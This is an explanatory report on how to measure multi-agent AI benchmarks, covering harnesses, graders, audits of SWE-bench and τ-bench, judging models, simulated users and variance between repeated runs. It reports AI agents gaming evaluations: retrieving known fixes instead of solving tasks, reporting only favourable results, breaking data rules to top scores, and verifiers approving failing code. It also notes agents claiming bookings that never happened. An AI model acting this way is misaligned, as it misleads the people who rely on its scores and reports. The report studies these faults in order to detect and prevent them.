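# Trustworthy evaluation of multi-agent AI systems: measurement principles for agent benchmarks

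## What a multi-agent benchmark score measures

In a multi-agent AI system, two or more language-model agents work on one task, and at least one reads another's output. Developers build such systems for jobs that seem too large or too varied for a single agent, such as writing and checking software or planning a trip with flights, hotels and local events. *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) traces research on multi-agent systems to the mid-1980s, when the field borrowed heavily from distributed computing and game theory.

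Researchers compare systems by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The score is usually one number, often the share of tasks solved. People use it to choose a model, rank designs or decide what to release to customers, and each of these uses requires something different from the test.

### The parts of an evaluation

The model is the trained language model alone, which takes in and produces text but cannot open a file or book a flight. The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. It assembles the text that the model receives at each step, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, handles errors, shortens the history when it gets too long and stops the process after some number of steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that the model retains nothing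 between steps except what the harness feeds back to it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together.

Developers often start from a framework, a software library for building agents, such as LangGraph, smolagents or LlamaIndex. Each framework has its own default prompts, tool formats and error handling, which affect results. Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) found in *MASEval* that among models of similar capability, the choice of framework mattered about as much as the choice of model. A configuration is one complete specification of a system, covering its models, harness, agent roles, message routes and budgets.

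A task consists of an instruction, a starting environment and a criterion of success. A run is one attempt at a task or at the whole task set. The trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, results and outcome. An agent's account in the trace can differ from what happened. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent's last message announces a booking, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

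A grader, which may be a program, a second model or a person, decides whether the agents did the task. Programs are fast and consistent but reject valid answers that nobody foresaw. A model handles free text better, but its verdicts can vary and need checking against human ones. People are slow and expensive. The evaluation infrastructure consists of the machines and software that prepare the environments, start the runs and collect the grades. Anthropic calls the software part the "evaluation harness", which is easy to confuse with the agent's own harness.

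### Common arrangements of agents

In the orchestrator-and-workers arrangement, one agent splits up the task, hands out the pieces and assembles the answers. Shu and colleagues' system works this way. The supervisor uses a tool called send_message, which takes a recipient and some content. The supervisor can message several specialists at once, then wait for their replies. A specialist can also supervise others. In their software team, a deployment agent reports to the supervisor and supervises two agents that handle infrastructure and applications.

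In a pipeline, or chain, each agent passes its result to the next. This suits work with a natural order, but an early mistake passes to later agents. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise, until they agree or until a vote or a judge decides the answer. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du et al., 2025) compares stars, trees and chains with a looser form, the mesh, in which connected agents write to each other directly and no central planner assigns the work.

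### What multi-agent benchmarks contain and how they score it

MultiAgentBench has six scenarios. In four of them the agents share a goal: drafting a research proposal, building structures in the game Minecraft, finding the cause of a database fault, and writing code. In the other two, a bargaining game and the deception game Werewolf, their goals conflict. Zhu and colleagues score the results in several ways. A task score rates the final product, by rule where a rule exists and by a judging model for research and bargaining. A coordination score averages a judging model's marks for communication and planning. There is also a milestone indicator. If a task has M milestones, the team has N agents, and agent j contributed to n_j milestones, then

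KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M).

Suppose four agents face ten milestones. If one agent reaches all ten alone, the indicator is 10/40, or 0.25. If all four contribute to every milestone, it is 1. Both teams reach all ten milestones, so the indicator mixes progress with how widely the agents share the work.

In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.00 for coordination but 0.21 for the task. A judging model bases the coordination score on the agents' messages and plans, so good-looking plans can earn a high score even when the agents build almost nothing.

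Shu and colleagues released their own benchmark, which later work calls MACS. It has 90 scenarios, 30 each in travel planning, mortgages and software development. One language model plays the customer, and another generates plausible results for the agents' tool calls. Each scenario comes with assertions, which are statements that must all be true for the conversation to count as a success. Some cover what the customer sees, and others cover what the customer doesn't see, such as whether an agent called the right tool. A judging model checks the assertions, and the goal success rate is the share of conversations in which all of them hold.

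On this measure, a team running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 27 of 30 scenarios (0.90) in every domain. A single agent with the same model and all the specialists' tools succeeded in 18 in travel (0.60), 24 in mortgages (0.80) and 16 in software (0.53). Shu and colleagues suggest that a single agent struggles with so many instructions, and they saw it choose wrong tools and make up tool parameters. Having too many tools cannot fully explain the results, since the gap was widest in software, which has four tools, while travel has 52. Shu and colleagues also wrote the assertions for the team and then reworded them for the single agent, which may have favoured the team's way of working. The judging model did fairly well in a separate check, where its verdicts on overall success matched the majority of three human annotators in 87% to 97% of conversations, depending on the domain.

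Researchers can score the same benchmark in different ways. Emde and colleagues gave partial credit for goals when they ran the travel and mortgage parts of MACS, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the 0.90.

Newer benchmarks make cooperation harder to avoid. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own permissions, so a personnel agent cannot access the IT department's records and has to delegate. The 300 tasks include opening incidents, scheduling meetings and approving requests under company policy. For work that changes records, three judging models check each agent's steps against a reference and the database changes, then decide by majority vote. A subtask passes only if every agent involved passes, and a task passes only if all its subtasks do. Under these rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro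 completed 78.33% of subtasks but only 50.00% of tasks on multi-step workflows.

General agent benchmarks, which many teams still use, may require little cooperation between agents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Bench*, sampled 50 tasks from each of three such benchmarks. In GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, 98% of the sampled tasks were single or mostly serial pieces of work. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, 74% were. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, lists what such benchmarks don't measure, including redundant work between agents, recovery when an agent fails and the number of tokens used for coordination (tokens are the word fragments that providers count to meter a model's use).

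Chen and colleagues built 48 tasks whose branches depend on one another, and let each system organise its agents in any way. Their progress score is the average share of goals achieved, and their resolved rate is the share of tasks completed in full. No system fully completed more than three of the 48 tasks.

### Three readings of one score

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency about a draft guide, lists defining objectives and choosing benchmarks as the first stage of an evaluation. The order matters because the same score can support quite different statements.

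Most leaderboards treat a score as a property of the model, which requires the test to separate the model from everything around it. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another, a gap that the model alone cannot explain. They accept two remedies. The first is a locked harness, where every model runs in the same specified harness and the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. The second is a factorial design, where researchers test every combination of model and harness to see whether the ranking changes between harnesses. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports factorial experiments that cross up to four models with four harnesses and run each task four times.

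The score can instead describe the whole configuration, as the share of these tasks that this team solved with these prompts, routes and budgets. That claim is more modest and better founded. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends treating scores as results of the model and harness together, and Emde and colleagues extend this to the entire multi-agent system. The test then needs a full specification, including spending limits, along with sound tasks, a sound grader and enough runs to show how much the result varies when nothing is changed. To credit one feature of the configuration, such as its reviewer, researchers also need a comparison in which little else changes.

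NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 statistical guide, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of items would have given a different score. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

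The most demanding way to interpret a score is as a forecast of performance in use. This requires tasks that resemble the real work in kind and proportion, a tested configuration that matches the one people will deploy, and a comparison of scores with results in the field. MACS lacks much of what such a forecast needs. Its simulated customer follows a written scenario for at most five turns, and its tools return invented results. Its goal success rate also excludes waiting time, which Shu and colleagues measured separately. In travel, a customer waited about 31 seconds per turn for the team and 14 for the single agent, so a firm concerned about impatient customers needs to know both the success rate and the waiting time.

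### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure, and reliability is how consistent the score is when the measurement is repeated. A score can have either one without the other.

A grader for the flight-booking agent could search the final message for the word "booked". If the agent writes that word every time, whether or not a reservation exists, it always scores 100%. This test is perfectly reliable but measures the wrong thing. A grader that checks the reservation database after ten realistic booking tasks measures the right thing, but the agent might get four right on Monday and eight on Tuesday with nothing changed in between. A single day's score is then a poor guide to the next. More runs would steady the average of the database test, but they would not make the word search measure whether the agent booked a flight.

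*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) borrows finer distinctions from psychological testing. Content validity is the extent to which the tasks cover the whole ability rather than only the part that is easy to test. Criterion validity is the extent to which scores agree with an outside standard, which would be success in real use if the score is meant as a forecast. Inter-rater reliability is the consistency of scoring, for instance whether two judges give the same trace the same mark.

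A score supports a claim about an agent's capability only if success requires that capability, a further condition that *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls protocol validity. An agent that finds the answer file has not shown that it can solve the problem. The same condition applies to cooperation. *AgentWorld* (2026) notes that a team can succeed while one agent does all the work and the others idle. The benchmark therefore adds a measure that works backwards through the trace from the actions that achieved the goal, using a language model to identify, round by round, which earlier actions made them possible. Unlike a plain success rate, this measure is designed to detect cooperation, though it depends on the model's judgement of cause.

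### An invented example: 62 tasks against 58

In a hypothetical example, a team of three agents (a planner, a coder and a reviewer) solves 62 of 100 programming tasks in one run. A single agent built on the same model solves 58 of the same tasks, also in one run. The developers would like to conclude that teamwork helps.

Real results can rest on just as little evidence. Chen and colleagues also ran each system once per task. With the model GPT-6 Luna, a team of agents called Meta-Team resolved three tasks and a single agent resolved two, but the counts were reversed with DeepSeek-Flash.

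At least six explanations fit the four-task gap in the invented case:

- Chance. A second run of either system could give a different total. The totals also hide how much the two systems overlap: the team may have solved the single agent's 58 and four more, or it may have gained 24 tasks and lost 20.
- The harness. Three roles mean three sets of instructions, and perhaps better error handling as well. The single agent might have gained just as much from the same care.
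- Extra computation. The reviewer gives every solution another look, and one agent with the same allowance might have used it to correct itself. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gives its single-agent controls a revision step for this reason.
- Faulty tasks or graders. If the tests expect a file in a place that the instructions never mention, a system that happens to put it there gains a point for nothing.
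- Machine conditions. The single agent may have run on a slower or busier machine and hit the time limit on a few tasks.
- A real benefit from cooperation. The planner may have divided the problems well, or the reviewer may have caught errors that the coder would have left in.

Several of these can hold at once, and they can have opposite effects on the score. A team that gains eight tasks because of its reviewer and loses four to a faulty grader also finishes four tasks ahead.

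## Audits of benchmark tasks and graders

If a team of agents solves 62 tasks and a single agent solves 58, part of the team's lead may come from a fault in the tests, and running both again would only reproduce the fault. Researchers look for such faults by auditing the benchmark. They read its tasks, its grader and the traces of past runs to find cases where an agent did the work but failed, or passed without doing it.

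Some auditors read the task files (instructions, reference solutions and grading scripts). Others check whether the grader's verdict fits the outcome, or compare an agent's own report with the record. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts audits in this way and adds audits of the tools that agents call, because every verdict relies on those tools.

### Task validity and outcome validity

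The Agentic Benchmark Checklist tells auditors what to look for. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew it up from a study of 17 popular benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building tests. It rests on two conditions:

target ability ⇔ task success ⇔ passing grade

Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task. If a task needs software that nobody installed, it lacks task validity because able agents fail. A grader that searches for the word "booked" lacks outcome validity because it can pass an agent that never made a booking.

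Task instructions should name the software versions, and outside services should stay available throughout the test. Each task should start in a clean environment that keeps the answers out of the agent's reach and doesn't rely on websites that may change. Someone should verify the reference answers and, ideally, supply a program that solves each task. Developers should also investigate odd results in trial runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

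The checklist's outcome checks depend on the type of grader. A grader that matches text should accept equivalent wordings, handle negation correctly and give no credit for guessing. If a model does the grading, developers should show how accurate and consistent it is and how often it agrees with people. People should verify the tests that grade code, and the tests should give the same result every time for the same code. Where agents change a database or files, the grader should accept every legitimate end state and check that nothing else changed. The last part of the checklist covers what developers report, including known faults.

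Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to see how much some of the faults mattered.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An idle agent scores 38% |
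| SWE-Lancer | Building software features | Poor separation of agents from the tests | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked judging model | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome part | Using a web browser | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

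The τ-bench result comes from tasks that the developers deliberately made impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. On the airline tasks, this do-nothing agent outscored an agent built on GPT-4o that solved 35% of them. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible, so the fault matters much less there.

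Developers can also use the checklist to repair benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used it to remove a 33-point overestimate on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications.

Applying such a list by hand is slow, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent. The agent read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them, and in 20.6% of the tasks that involve agents and tools. People checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. If the 73% rate held for the agent tasks, about 15% of those tasks would have a confirmed major fault, not counting any that the auditing agent missed.

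### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench takes each problem, along with its tests, from a repair that an open-source project had already made. The agent doesn't see the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, so they rejected working fixes. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

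OpenAI picked these problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate cannot be extrapolated to the other 362. Still, the roughly 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

OpenAI then also audited SWE-Bench Pro. According to its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first screened the 731 public tasks using their instructions, tests and models' attempts. It flagged 286, which then went through two parallel reviews.

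In one review, AI agents explored each project's code, ran tests and studied failed attempts several times per task, and a researcher then made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the description, tests and reference solution before they consulted the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

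OpenAI sorts the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify, and reject working solutions.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete repairs can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

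Low-coverage tests inflate scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. A model at 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. The engineers considered 249 of the tasks broken, which leaves 482. Even if the model solved all 482, it must also have passed at least 105 of the tasks they considered broken. Weak tests could account for some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer.

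OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

If a benchmark is built from public code fixes, a model may have seen the answers in training. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

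An agent can also come across the answer while it works. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, looked for this in a 2026 audit, described in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix rather than worked one out.

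Cursor then restricted access to the web and to the projects' histories and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so subtracting the same amount from every model's score would not correct the results.

The 63% overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on retrieval. The model looked up repairs for roughly 400 tasks, but its score fell by 14.1 points under the restrictions, or about 103 tasks, so it could apparently have solved most of the 400 by itself. The drop may also have other causes, because the restrictions blocked ordinary uses of the web such as reading documentation. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt.

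Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. However, the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell more on SWE-Bench Pro than that of any other model in the study.

Keeping the answers from agents can work in other fields. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. In a pilot on the original code, agents gamed the evaluation severely in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only favourable results. The researchers then kept the test data away from the working agent, had a second agent do the scoring and had a third read the traces. The third agent flagged no run on any of the 20 benchmarks in the main study. Because a poor auditor could have missed cheating, the researchers tested auditing agents from three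 model families on the pilot traces. All of them caught every known case, but the test didn't cover kinds of cheating that were absent from the pilot.

### Judging models in multi-agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, none of which tests teamwork. An audit of a team benchmark also has to check whether success required cooperation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews the benchmarks used for multi-agent systems and finds that most report task success alone, with no measure of parallel work, collaboration quality or communication overhead.

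*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pass rate can hide whether agents keep to their assigned roles. Its teams have a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that writes the code and a verifier that approves or rejects the result. In one version, only the prompts define these roles. In the other, the operating system stops each agent from doing another's job. The pass rates were statistically indistinguishable, but verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times when the operating system enforced the roles. With prompts alone, one agent often took on another's work.

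Kim and colleagues also compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of a fixed grading script. Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that the script rejected, with rates from 36% to 77% depending on the model. Many runs ended without a verdict, and counting those as non-approvals lowers the 49.4% to 22.3%. The rate of the opposite error, rejecting submissions that the script accepted, stayed below 19%.

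Kim and colleagues warn that judging models may be as lenient as the verifiers they studied, and that MultiAgentBench's coordination score may therefore give teams too much credit. This is an argument by analogy, since their verifiers approved software from inside a team, whereas MultiAgentBench's judge scores messages and plans from outside. Still, it is a reason to check such scores against human verdicts or a fixed script.

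*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) provides more direct evidence. An agent answered a question, saw answers from six simulated colleagues and then answered again. Judging models rated the revised answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the colleagues' messages in view. The answer was the same both times, so any consistent difference between the ratings came from the judge.

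On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate answers higher when the colleagues it could see were right and lower when they were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o, tended to do the opposite, and a sixth judge's ratings hardly changed. Two studies of the same team could therefore reach different conclusions if they used different judges, or if only one showed its judge the conversation.

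The judges also disagreed with each other when they saw only the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.235 for the four open-weight judges. Guerra et al. then had the judges score answers already known to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges also had the correct answer for reference, the gap widened, with averages of 4.90 and 1.60. Most of the judges were small models and the colleagues' messages were artificial, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger judges reading real conversations. Any team could repeat the test on its own judge with a few answers of known quality.

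Judging models do better with concrete questions. *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which agents pursue several goals, reports a manual check of 2,880 of its judge's decisions. The judge matched the manual check on 96.8% of decisions about whether one goal depended on another, but on 81.6% of decisions about whether an agent's unprompted help was useful, which are closer to the judgements needed to score coordination.

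### Simulated users

Many tests of single agents use a language model to play the customer, as MACS does. This keeps tests cheap and repeatable, but the simulated customer can make a task easier or harder than a real customer would.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulators were wordier, more polite and quicker to volunteer information. Very short messages made up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's. Instructing a simulator to behave more like the people in the study brought some of its habits closer to theirs but lowered its overall similarity score.

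The study also compared τ-bench's grader with human judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Either the people or the grader may be wrong, since a customer may be happy with a booking that breaks the airline's rules. With this much disagreement, the automatic score is a poor measure of customer satisfaction.

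*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap larger than many of the improvements researchers report between agents.

The researchers also recruited people to act as customers in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of this may be chance, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better on the next attempt. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English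 and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a benchmark with one simulated customer cannot reveal.

Other user simulators appear more accurate. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that must consult a user, found only four errors in a review of 312 simulated replies. The review asked whether a person would plausibly have replied the same way, which is an easier standard than a comparison with real people. The paper also describes its scores as stable across simulator models, although one agent's completion score was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5.

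As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

### Cheap checks

A full audit like OpenAI's takes many engineers, but a small team can catch some of the worst faults in an afternoon.

One check is to run an agent that does nothing. Such an agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, so a score of 40% there is very weak evidence that an agent can do the tasks.

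Another check is to run a known correct solution through the grader. If that solution fails, the environment, the grader or the solution itself is broken. This check is especially good at catching tasks that worked at release but broke later because outside software or a website changed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 12 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

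A reference solution won't expose tests that are too strict, because the people who wrote the tests usually wrote the solution too, and it passes. For example, the official repair for the task with the unmentioned function name passes because it contains that function. A second solution, written from the instructions alone, is a better check for this fault. Reference solutions can also be wrong, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists faulty logic and mishandled data among the defects to look for in them.

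Teams can also use existing results to spot tasks that may be broken. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises that if no agent passes a task in many attempts, teams should treat it as probably broken until someone has inspected it.

Finally, auditors should read a random sample of both passing and failing traces. They often read only failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, so it can find good work that the grader rejected but not bad work that it accepted. If a reader checks n random passes and finds no false ones, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 50 passes, that is 6%, more than the four-point gap between the invented team and the single agent.

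### Effects on rankings and disagreement between auditors

A list of broken tasks does not show which system is better. If a fault lowers every system's score by the same amount, the ranking does not change. Neither of OpenAI's audits includes a new ranking with the broken tasks repaired.

When Wang and colleagues dropped the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. But dropping tasks that most agents fail usually raises the average, whether or not the tasks are faulty.

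Repairing the tasks and rerunning the agents is more convincing. Buchanan and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench after finding faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. They tested 19 agents on the old and new versions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some scores still changed by as much as 12 points, and some agents moved by up to three places. The two weakest agents lost points, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them anyway.

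Leaked answers can change a ranking more. Jain reports results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark with several programming languages. When access to the answers was restricted, the top three kept their order, but Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. In both studies, the ranking stayed broadly the same but was not reliable enough to separate systems with close scores, such as those four tasks apart in 100.

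Auditors also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the Terminal-Bench audit, two cheaper models agreed on whether to flag a task in 69 of 89 cases, or 78%. They would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.55. Two stronger auditing agents reached a kappa of 0.80, even though they also had to name the type of fault.

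An audit's findings also depend on whether the auditor can read traces of past runs. Wang and colleagues ran their auditing agent on the task files alone, then again with traces. On average, only 53% of the major faults it found with traces had also counted as major without them. Some faults, such as an environment that has changed since release, show up only when an agent runs.

Agreement between auditors doesn't prove them right, because they can miss the same faults. Buchanan and colleagues tried their method on 34 tasks from another collection, and human reviewers then checked all 34. The reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks that the auditing agents had flagged. They also found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader whose results varied from run to run, and a question with two plausible answers.

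## Repeated runs of an unchanged system

Even after auditors repair a benchmark's tasks and grader, a score from a single run still depends partly on luck. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, so an agent can take a different route through the same task on each run. Researchers measure the effect on scores by running an unchanged system many times. The spread of those scores shows how large a gap between two systems must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

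### Ten runs of the same agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran in nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and in R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. In each harness, they ran the model at its recommended temperature and at 0. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely token. Ten runs in each of the 12 conditions produced 60,000 traces.

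| Model | Harness | Tasks solved at recommended temperature | Tasks solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

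The percentages are averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. Depending on the condition, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, or 11 to 30 tasks. At its recommended temperature, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A developer who got the worst run before changing a prompt and the best run afterwards would report a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

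At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, but tiny numerical differences from software and hardware can change which token that is, so its output can still vary between runs. Lowering the temperature did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and harness, and increased it in four. The lower temperature also changed the performance being measured, as DeepSWE-preview's solve rate fell by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym.

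Bjarnason and colleagues also compared traces token by token to find where they first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were asked to add a feature to Django, a web framework, and began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One run then looked in a single file, put its code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

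The researchers conclude that small early differences grow into different outcomes, and they expect longer tasks to vary more. But runs of the same task nearly always diverge early, even when they end with the same result, so early divergence alone cannot explain why some tasks succeed in some runs and fail in others. The prediction about longer tasks also needs testing on other benchmarks.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

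Repeated attempts allow three measures of success. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and solves task i in c_i of those attempts, the estimates are

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ c_i / m

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

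pass^k = (1/N) × Σ [C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 when b is larger than a. For a task that an agent solves in 4 of 10 attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. So in a typical set of five attempts, the agent solved about 15% of the tasks every time, failed 47% every time and had mixed results on the remaining 37%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves many tasks almost every time and fails many others almost every time.

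The right measure depends on how people will use the system. pass@1 suits a customer who asks a question once. pass@k suits work where someone can make several attempts and recognise a good one, such as programming with a thorough set of tests. Without a way to recognise success, users can't achieve the 52.9%, because they don't know which of the five attempts to keep. pass^k suits unattended work where every failure is serious, such as issuing refunds.

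An agent may solve many more tasks at least once than it solves every time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three. Other agents are far more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. In one setup, it fully solved 45 tasks at least once and 40 every time.

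Keeping the best of several attempts can favor runs that broke the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of harness and model 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. With such runs rejected, the best of three attempts was reliably better than a single attempt.

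### The error of an average score

A benchmark's average score has two sources of random error. A different selection of tasks might have been easier or harder, and the same system might do better or worse on another attempt at the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For N tasks with K runs each,

variance of the average = between-task variance / N + within-task variance / (N × K)

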